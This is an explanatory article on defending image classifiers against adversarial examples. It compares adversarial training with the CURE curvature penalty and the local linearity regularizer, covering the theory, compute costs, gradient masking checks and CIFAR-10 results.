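# Curvature and local-linearity regularization as alternatives to adversarial training

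## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the shape of the loss

Curvature regularization and local-linearity regularization train image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gets them wrong. Both methods add a penalty to the training objective that is large when the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) bends sharply as the input image changes. Adversarial training, the standard defense, instead generates altered images throughout training and fits the classifier to them. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) still describes it as the most reliable defense known, but one that takes an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary training. This extra computation is the main reason for interest in the penalties.

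### Adversarial examples and the pixel limit

Early researchers found adversarial examples in every kind of network they tested. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, which was enough to change the label it received from GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. They also noted that the same altered image often fools networks with different designs and training data.

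Researchers compare defenses under a threat model, which is a rule for what the attacker may do. The usual one treats an image x as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The attacker knows the network's weights and may add any perturbation δ that changes each number by at most ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, as long as every number stays between 0 and 1. The most common radius ε on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range.

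Changes this small do damage because they add up across many inputs. In a linear model with weights w, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 inputs, ε = 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the output shifts by almost 1, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

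The pixel limit is an imperfect stand-in for "a person would still see the same thing". In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study with human subjects and estimated that about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target at 8/255. Their best model reached 74%, still well short of 90%.

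### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image by the worst loss within the attacker's reach:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If this quantity is close to zero, the network has no adversarial examples within the radius, whatever method an attacker uses to look for them.

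Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, computes a new gradient after each one, and clips any pixel change that has gone beyond ε:

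δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, +ε )

It usually starts from a random point within the radius. The weight update then uses the altered image in place of the original training image.

To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They justified training on the altered images with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, which implies that the weight gradient at the true worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes an exact maximizer and a smoother loss than these networks have, so it motivates the method but doesn't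 prove that it works. If the inner search fails, the weights adapt to a point that isn't the worst one.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps at 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the name of the attack, since the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

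### What ten steps cost

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes derivatives. An attack with T steps adds T more pairs of passes, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts adversarial training at T + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, or eleven times for a ten-step attack. The attack's passes have to run one pair after another because each step starts where the last one ended.

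Bartoldson and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and found that adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. During an attack, the backward pass computes derivatives only for the image and takes about as many operations as a forward pass. In ordinary training, it also computes derivatives for the weights and takes about twice as many. If a forward pass is 1 unit, an ordinary training step takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2. Ten attack steps take 20 units. Their training loss, TRADES, compares the outputs on the clean and altered images and adds another 7, for a total of 27. With the plain min-max objective, the total is 20 + 3 = 23, a little under eight times ordinary training.

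By this count, FGSM training takes 2 + 3 = 5 units of compute, about 1.7 times as much as ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses a simpler count, in which one epoch (one pass through the training data) of FGSM training takes as much compute as two ordinary epochs. By either count, most of the compute in adversarial training comes from taking many attack steps.

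Measured training times also differ, but by less. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method. PGD training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM training took 1,996, a ratio of about 3.5. The burden was more obvious on older hardware. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues took about four days on one graphics processor.

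### Slope, curvature and local linearity

If one gradient step could find adversarial examples as effective as those found with ten, most of the extra computation in adversarial training would be unnecessary. Whether it can depends on the shape of the loss around each image, which the gradient and Hessian describe.

The input gradient g = ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss at an image with respect to each pixel value. It differs from the gradient with respect to the weights, which is used to train the network. The input Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which give the rate at which each entry of g changes with each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, H is 3,072 × 3,072, with about 9.4 million entries. Each eigenvalue of H gives the rate at which the slope changes along a particular direction in image space. The loss curves upward along that direction if the eigenvalue is positive,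 curves downward if it is negative, and is straight if it is zero.

Near the image, slope and curvature together approximate the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The loss is locally linear when the error |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| stays small for every δ within the radius. The inner maximization is then easy. Each pixel value contributes gᵢδᵢ to the change in loss, so the best choice is the FGSM perturbation, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant within the radius.

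FGSM finds the worst point within the radius if no entry of the gradient changes sign there, even if the loss is not linear. Each pixel change that FGSM makes then keeps raising the loss up to the full radius. For example, logistic regression has a curved loss, but Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM is exact for it.

The curvature term grows with the square of the radius, while the slope term grows linearly. A loss can therefore be close to linear at 2/255 and far from linear at 8/255 or 16/255. Even a small amount of curvature can be enough to change the prediction. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 could add up to roughly ½ × 1.74² ≈ 1.5 to the loss. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, the predicted label flips once the loss passes 0.69.

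### A loss curve in one dimension

Suppose an image has a single pixel, and let t be the change to it as a fraction of the allowed radius, so that t runs from −1 to 1. A straight loss, 0.5 + 0.4t, and a bent one, 0.5 + 0.4 sin(πt), both equal 0.5 at t = 0, initially increase as t rises from 0, and have a maximum of 0.9 within the radius.

| Change t | Straight loss | Bent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
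| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

FGSM computes the slope at t = 0, which is positive, and steps directly to t = 1. On the straight loss, this is the point of highest loss. On the bent loss, the step passes over the peak at t = 0.5 and ends where the loss is no higher than at the start. The classifier therefore looks safe under FGSM, although every change between 0.2 and 0.8 makes it err. PGD with steps of 0.2 climbs to 0.6, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 at a loss of 0.88. It comes close to the true maximum because it recomputes the slope after each step.

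Something similar happens in real networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255. The network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under twenty-step PGD, so FGSM missed a damaging change for more than a third of the test images. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, it kept 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

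Upward bending causes a different problem, because it makes the worst point worse. The loss 0.5 + 0.1t reaches only 0.6 at the edge of the radius and never crosses 0.69. With an added upward bend of 0.2t², it crosses at about t = 0.76, although the loss and the slope at the center are the same as before. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a similar picture to argue that curvature brings adversarial examples closer. In one dimension, FGSM still finds the worst point when the loss bends upward, whereas downward bending hides it from a one-step attack. With thousands of pixels the two problems mix, because a direction with little slope at the center may bend upward so strongly that the loss rises higher there than in the direction FGSM picks. Still, making the attack accurate and making the network harder to fool are separate reasons for wanting a flat loss, and the methods that follow rely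 on them to different degrees.

### Curvature in a network made of straight pieces

There is an apparent difficulty with all this. Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear: it divides the space of images into a great many regions, and inside each one its raw outputs, the logits, are exactly linear in the pixels. The second derivatives of the logits are then zero almost everywhere. (The cross-entropy loss adds some curvature of its own on top of the logits, but the objection stands for the network itself.)

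The answer is that an attack covers a finite distance. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border, and a perturbation of 8/255 may cross many borders. The function |t|, which is the sum of two ReLUs, has zero second derivative everywhere except at t = 0, yet its slope goes from −1 to 1 between one side and the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure curvature as a difference between gradients at two points a distance h apart in a direction z:

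Hz ≈ ( ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ) / h

When h is comparable in scale to the attack, the finite difference measures how the loss bends over that distance rather than at a single point. It also avoids computing the 9.4 million entries of H, since each direction requires only one more gradient.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured linearity directly by computing where a network's linear pieces begin and end along the line between two images. An image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Their calculation that many small changes add up still holds, because it concerns the slope of the loss, and a very steep loss is easy to attack even if it is perfectly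 straight.

### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking occurs when a gradient-based attack fails even though damaging perturbations exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as occurring when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. The cause may be a spiky loss with many local peaks, as in the defense examined there, or a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also includes defenses whose randomness scrambles the gradient.

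Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of one-step adversarial training. Wong and colleagues gave the name to runs in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, often within one epoch, while the network still resists the FGSM attack it trains on. Pan identifies the end state as gradient masking. The bent curve above shows how a network can resist FGSM but fail under PGD. The training loss is low at t = 1, but training does not act on the peak at t = 0.5.

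Gradient masking is a particular worry for the methods in this field because they act on input gradients by design. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can make a network hard to attack with gradient methods while it is still vulnerable. Any claim that a penalty improves robustness therefore needs a test that does not depend on one kind of gradient attack.

### AutoAttack

The usual test of adversarial robustness is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the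 step size and restarts from the best point so far.

One version maximizes cross-entropy. This has a known weakness: when the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. A defender can bring this about, even by accident, by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes no decision. The other version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

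−( z_y − largest other logit ) / ( largest logit − third-largest logit )

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. The constant cancels out of the fraction. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class, and tries nine such classes in turn.

Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes, rather than maximizing a loss within the radius. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network. Against networks without masking, it is often the weakest of the four attacks.

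An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein combine attacks because an individual attack fails badly on some networks, while in their tests at least one of the others always worked. Attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different images, so together they break more than any one alone. The settings stay the same for every network and dataset, which removes a common source of inflated results: defenders testing with a badly chosen step size or too few steps. When Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on about 50 published models, nearly all of them had lower accuracy than previously reported.

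Fixed settings also have a drawback, because an attack designed for a particular defense may do better. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein had to change the procedure, averaging gradients over 20 runs and leaving out FAB. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Replacement, support, or neither

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that adversarial training works mainly because it lowers the curvature of the loss. In their view, penalizing curvature directly can replace adversarial training, giving comparable robustness with less computation.

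Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose a penalty to support one-step adversarial training with FGSM, so the network still trains on attacked images. They argue that FGSM training breaks down when the loss stops being locally linear, and that a penalty that keeps gradients aligned within the perturbation radius keeps the single step accurate.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) blame catastrophic overfitting partly on perturbations of fixed size and direction. Their method changes the attack by adjusting its step length during training according to the geometry of the loss. They report that this prevents catastrophic overfitting across datasets and architectures with the same settings.

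## The case for penalizing curvature instead of training on attacks

Adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, so the flatter loss it produces could be the cause of the robustness or only a side effect. To show that it is the cause, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much adversarial training flattens the loss and worked out why a flatter loss should put adversarial examples farther from the original images. They then trained networks without attacked images, using a penalty on curvature called curvature regularization (CURE), to see whether the networks would become robust.

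### Adversarial fine-tuning flattens the loss

They started with two ResNet-18 networks that had finished ordinary training, one on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples for 20 epochs and the SVHN network for 10. Fine-tuning a finished network makes it easier to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch.

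The attack, DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Unlike PGD, which searches for the highest loss within a fixed radius, DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian before and after adversarial fine-tuning, sorted them by size, and averaged them over 100 random test images. They call the result the curvature profile. On CIFAR-10, the original network had a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Plotting its profile required an axis from −2 to 4, while the fine-tuned network's profile fits on an axis from −0.04 to 0.06. The SVHN network also became much flatter.

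Fine-tuning brought both DeepFool and FGSM closer to twenty-step PGD in effectiveness. At a radius of 4/255, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under DeepFool was 11.0% before fine-tuning, well above its accuracy under PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 57.5%, within one percentage point of the PGD figure. The group calls this somewhat paradoxical because the network is more robust, yet a simple attack is now about as effective as a complex one.

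More recent measurements support this part of the argument. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured a related quantity, the curvature of the surface on which two classes have equal scores. In their CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training moved this surface away from the test images and flattened it. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. The difference in curvature between normally and adversarially trained networks was larger along the directions an attacker would use than along random ones.

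Adversarial training flattens both the loss and the decision boundary. That alone doesn't show that flatness protects the network, since the training could produce flatness and robustness independently.

### How far away the nearest adversarial example is

To connect the two, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a theorem about a two-class problem. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly, so that its loss L(x) is below the threshold t at which the label flips (0.69 for cross-entropy). Let

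- c = t − L(x) be the loss margin, the amount by which an attacker must raise the loss;
- g be the input gradient at x, with Euclidean length ‖g‖;
- ν be the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian at x, assumed not to be negative, and u its eigenvector, with length 1.

Let r* be the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that raises the quadratic approximation of the loss to t. Theorem 1 gives a lower and an upper bound on its length:

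(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 )

A perturbation of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α through the slope and ½να² through the curvature. The total has to reach c, and solving that quadratic for α gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u, the direction of strongest upward curvature, until the loss reaches the threshold. The shortest successful perturbation can't be longer than this one.

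The table works through both bounds for a gradient norm of 1 and a loss margin of 1. The upper bound also depends on how closely the gradient lines up with u, and here g·u is 0.5, the value the group uses in its own illustration. (Cross-entropy in a two-class problem cannot actually give a margin above 0.69, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.)

| Curvature ν | Lower bound on distance | Upper bound on distance |
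|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

With no curvature, the lower bound is c/‖g‖, the margin divided by the slope. If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, the lower bound is (√9 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and (√25 − 1)/12 ≈ 0.33 at a curvature of 12. The lower and upper bounds both fall as curvature rises, as the group wanted to show. When the curvature ν is large, both are close to √(2c/ν), so quadrupling the curvature roughly halves them.

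The gradient norm matters too, and by this theorem, reducing it helps much more when the curvature is low. If the gradient norm drops from 1 to 0.5, the lower bound doubles from 1 to 2 when there is no curvature, but rises only from 0.50 to 0.59 when the curvature is 4. The claim that lower curvature means more robustness holds only if the gradient norm and the margin are fixed, and training changes all three together.

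The theorem's main assumption is that a quadratic approximation using the Hessian at x stays accurate all the way to the decision boundary. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound that doesn't need this approximation. They use the difference between two class scores instead of the loss, and the largest Hessian norm in a ball around the image. If the Hessian norm is the same throughout the ball, their bound for Euclidean distance reduces to the same formula as the lower bound above. With a gradient norm of 1, a score margin of 1 and a Hessian norm of 4, it again gives 0.5.

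The general form of the claim therefore still holds, but ν has to be the largest curvature anywhere in the neighborhood. Low curvature at the image gives no guarantee if the loss curves sharply a little farther out. The bound also requires continuous second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks. Finding the largest curvature in the ball takes so much computation that Mustafa and colleagues go back to the Hessian at the image when they train, assuming that it is representative.

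### From squared eigenvalues to one extra gradient

CURE starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is small only if every eigenvalue is close to zero. Squaring penalizes downward curvature as much as upward curvature. Theorem 1 doesn't justify penalizing downward curvature, since it involves only the largest eigenvalue, but downward curvature makes a one-step attack overshoot.

Computing 3,072 eigenvalues for every training image is out of the question. The sum of squares, however, equals an average over random directions:

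λ₁² + … + λ_d² = trace(H²) = E‖Hz‖²

Here z is a random vector whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The gradient difference that the group uses to measure curvature then stands in for Hz:

E‖Hz‖² ≈ (1/h²) · E‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

This still takes too much computation. Each new direction z requires another backward pass, and most random directions capture little of the curvature because only a few eigenvalues are large. If a single eigenvalue dominated the profile, a random direction of length 1 would pick up on average 1/3,072, or about 0.03%, of that eigenvalue's square. The group therefore replaces the average with one direction that it expects to be strongly curved.

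The direction it chose is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1:

z = sign(∇L(x)) / ‖sign(∇L(x))‖

Part of the justification is that, over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the absolute cosine between the input gradient and the top eigenvector averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. Two random directions in this space would have a cosine of around 0.02. A direction with a cosine of 0.43 captures at least 0.43², or about 18%, of the square of the top eigenvalue, and one with a cosine of 0.90 at least 81%. The group used the sign of the gradient because the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, but reports that the gradient itself works almost as well.

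Earlier work also suggested that a small number of directions are important. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, averaged Hessians of class-score differences at points near the decision boundary and extracted the most curved directions. Moving images further along a direction of strong positive curvature pushed more of them into one particular class, whatever they originally showed. According to the paper, flat directions should have a negligible effect on the label.

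With this choice of z, and with the factor 1/h² absorbed into a weight γ, the training objective for each image becomes

L(x) + γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The altered image x + hz enters only through its gradient.

### What the step length does

The step length h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay nearly constant. On CIFAR-10 the group raised it from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then kept it there. Since z has length 1 and spreads evenly over 3,072 pixel values, a step of 1.5 changes each of them by 1.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.027. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this is about 7/255, just short of the attack radius of 8/255. (The group describes its pixel values as running from 0 to 255. On that scale the step would be less than a thirtieth of one brightness level, which would hardly fit its stated aim of measuring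 larger-scale changes, so the 0-to-1 scale seems the more likely one.)

In effect, CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient close to the point where FGSM would land. A much shorter step could easily miss the relevant curvature. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) explains why using logistic regression with weights w. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, the input gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖ and the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. At p = 0.999, both are close to zero unless the weights are very large, so the loss looks flat. If an attack then lowers p to 0.5, the gradient's length grows from 0.001‖w‖ to 0.5‖w‖, an increase about seventy times larger than the Hessian at the original image would predict.

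Ma and colleagues had this problem with their own penalty, which uses the slope as well as the curvature, whereas CURE uses only the curvature. When they computed the penalty at the unaltered image, their networks became almost 100% confident and the penalty stopped working. They avoided this by first moving the image with one attack step. CURE's long step helps in a similar way, since one of its two gradients comes from far outside the image's immediate surroundings. But the problem can still occur, because a network that is extremely confident at both points has two tiny gradients, so their difference is tiny too, even if the predicted label changes a little farther on or in another direction.

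CURE resembles FGSM training, but FGSM training lowers the loss at the perturbed point, while CURE makes the gradient there match the gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at a large radius overfit to the narrow set of examples it produces and have no robustness to PGD. If CURE produces a robust network using the same perturbation direction, the benefit must come from something other than fitting the labels of FGSM examples.

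### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to two normally trained networks, a ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-28×10. They fine-tuned each for 20 epochs, with γ = 4 for the ResNet and γ = 8 for the WideResNet, and attacked them with twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
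| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Twenty epochs of CURE thus took the ResNet-18 from no robustness to about five-sixths of what adversarial training achieves, and the larger network to about nine-tenths. CURE's clean accuracy was slightly better than adversarial training's on the ResNet-18, but on the larger network its clean and robust accuracy were both about four points lower.

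The group took the figures for its adversarial baselines from Mądry and colleagues instead of training the baselines itself. Mądry and colleagues had made the layers of a standard residual network ten times wider, whereas CURE used a WideResNet-28×10. Differences in architecture and training may have increased or reduced the gap.

The SVHN result is similar. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 using CURE with h = 1.25, raising γ in stages from 4 to 12. Clean accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.3% without CURE, and accuracy under ten-step PGD at a radius of 12/255 was 28.4%, compared with 0.9%. For adversarial training, they cite 93% clean accuracy and 33% under attack, again from another group's paper.

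CURE lowers the CIFAR-10 networks' clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Jetley and colleagues found that networks rely for much of their classification on the same few directions in which they are most vulnerable, so suppressing the response to those directions should also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. But adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, and for the ResNet-18 the drop is larger than with CURE.

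Ma and colleagues wanted to include CURE in their comparison on CIFAR-10 but could not reproduce its published results. They had the same trouble with the local linearity regularizer (LLR). These failures make the original figures weaker evidence than results several groups have obtained, but they don't show that the figures are wrong, since the cause could be implementation details or sensitive settings.

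The method's practical advantage is that it takes less computation than adversarial training. By the group's count, the penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes about ten. CURE also fine-tunes an existing network for 20 epochs, whereas adversarial training starts from scratch. The count of two leaves out the double backpropagation needed to update the weights, so the actual saving is smaller than the two-to-ten ratio suggests.

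### Checks for gradient masking

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked the WideResNet for gradient masking in two ways, first by giving PGD more steps. Accuracy was 41.4% with 20 steps and 41.1% with both 40 and 100. The 20-step attack had evidently not stopped too early, but a longer run may fail for the same reason as a shorter one.

They also used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the procedure. The attacker draws a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and computes the loss after adding a small multiple of the pattern to the image and after subtracting it. The attacker uses the difference between the two losses to estimate the slope along that pattern, and averages over many patterns to estimate the whole gradient. The attacker then uses this estimate to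 take a step, moving the image back within the allowed radius if necessary. Because the estimate comes from losses at points a small distance apart, it can still work where the exact gradient is useless.

The network kept 44.5% accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, which is more than it kept under PGD. One would expect the opposite if CURE had only made the gradients less useful to attackers. The group also compared the two attacks on each of 1,000 test images. For most images, both attacks ended with about the same gap between the scores of the correct and wrong classes. SPSA found a clearly stronger perturbation for only a few.

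These checks were reasonable for 2018 and make severe masking unlikely. They are less demanding than the current standard, AutoAttack, which did not exist yet. SPSA still climbs an estimated slope, so it can get stuck when the loss is flat near the image and rises steeply only farther away. The attacks give an upper limit on the network's robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

### Cause or by-product

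The group concludes that reduced curvature drives the robustness gained from adversarial training and is "not a mere by-product" of it. Their main evidence is the CURE experiment, in which the network becomes robust even though the training loss never includes an attacked image. They add that the CURE network ends up with nearly the same curvature profile as the adversarially fine-tuned one, and that curvature falls during CURE training while accuracy under PGD rises. The penalty covers only one direction per image, but the estimated sum of squared eigenvalues over all directions also falls, so the network doesn't simply move its curvature to other directions.

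This is better evidence than the original correlation, because the group intervened on curvature and robustness changed. But CURE can reduce the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. If training halves all of a network's input gradients, the CURE penalty drops to a quarter, even though the loss surface keeps its shape and only shrinks in height. By Theorem 1, a smaller slope also moves adversarial examples farther away. The paper's training curves show curvature and accuracy but not slope, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

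The abstract describes CURE's robustness as "on par with adversarial training", which is generous given that it trails by 4.4 and 7.4 points on CIFAR-10. In the body of the paper, the researchers concede that the results are slightly worse. They suggest that adversarial training may have higher-order effects that a second-order analysis leaves out, or that their choices of γ and h may not have been the best. They also say their main aim was to analyze why adversarial training works, not to outperform it.

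## The case for penalizing departures from linearity

CURE compares the gradients at two points along one chosen direction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, proposed a penalty that covers the whole perturbation radius. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) searches for the point where the loss departs furthest from its linear approximation at the original image, then trains the network to reduce that departure. They developed it because adversarial training breaks down when the attack takes too few steps, and taking enough steps requires a lot of computation.

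### What training against weak attacks does to the loss

Training against a weak attack can make the loss so jagged that the attack misses damaging perturbations nearby, a problem called gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) documented this jaggedness in networks trained with one-step attacks. Gradient masking was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of the nine defenses it examined from a 2018 conference relied on some form of it.

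On a linear loss, by contrast, FGSM finds the worst point, so it doesn't miss adversarial examples. Qin and colleagues therefore penalize nonlinearity during training. They expect this to make a short search accurate, so that training no longer needs many attack steps.

### The linearity error

For a perturbation δ, the linearity error is the gap between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at the original image predicts:

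g(δ; x) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

(The letter g here stands for this error, and ∇L(x) for the input gradient.) The local linearity measure is the largest such error within the radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(δ; x)

The bent loss 0.5 + 0.4 sin(πt), on which FGSM failed in the one-pixel example, shows what γ can detect. Its slope at the center is 0.4π ≈ 1.26, so the straight-line prediction at t = 1, where FGSM lands, is 1.76. The actual loss there is 0.50, so the error is 1.26, the largest within the radius. For the straight loss 0.5 + 0.4t, the error is zero everywhere.

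Qin and colleagues measured γ in WideResNet-28-10 networks they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 1 to 16 PGD steps. The robust accuracies come from their strongest attack, which was multi-targeted.

| PGD steps in training | Rough size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
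| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so when the linear approximation's error, γ, is around 10, the gradient is useless for predicting the loss elsewhere in the radius. Both γ and robust accuracy change abruptly as the number of attack steps used in training rises from two to four, and robust accuracy hardly changes after that. This is only a correlation, like the curvature profiles in the previous section. The estimates of γ also come from a 50-step search, which can only understate the true maximum.

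A γ of 0.1 is small in absolute terms, but it doesn't mean that the network responds linearly across the whole radius. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can move before a network's features, rather than its loss, depart from their linear prediction by more than a 10% tolerance. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median distance along random directions was 0.23 brightness levels (steps of 1/255). Adversarial training at radii from 1/255 to 4/255 raised it to between 0.38 and 0.46, still far short of the four levels that a radius of 4/255 allows. With training at 8/255, it was only 0.09. Adversarially trained networks may therefore have a low γ in good part because their loss changes less overall, as well as because it is more linear.

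### A bound on the change in loss

Qin and colleagues justify the penalty with a short proposition. For every perturbation δ within the radius,

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇L(x) | + γ(ε, x)

To prove it, add and subtract the linear prediction:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ·∇L(x) + [ L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) ]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The absolute value of the bracketed term is g(δ; x), which is at most γ(ε, x) by definition.

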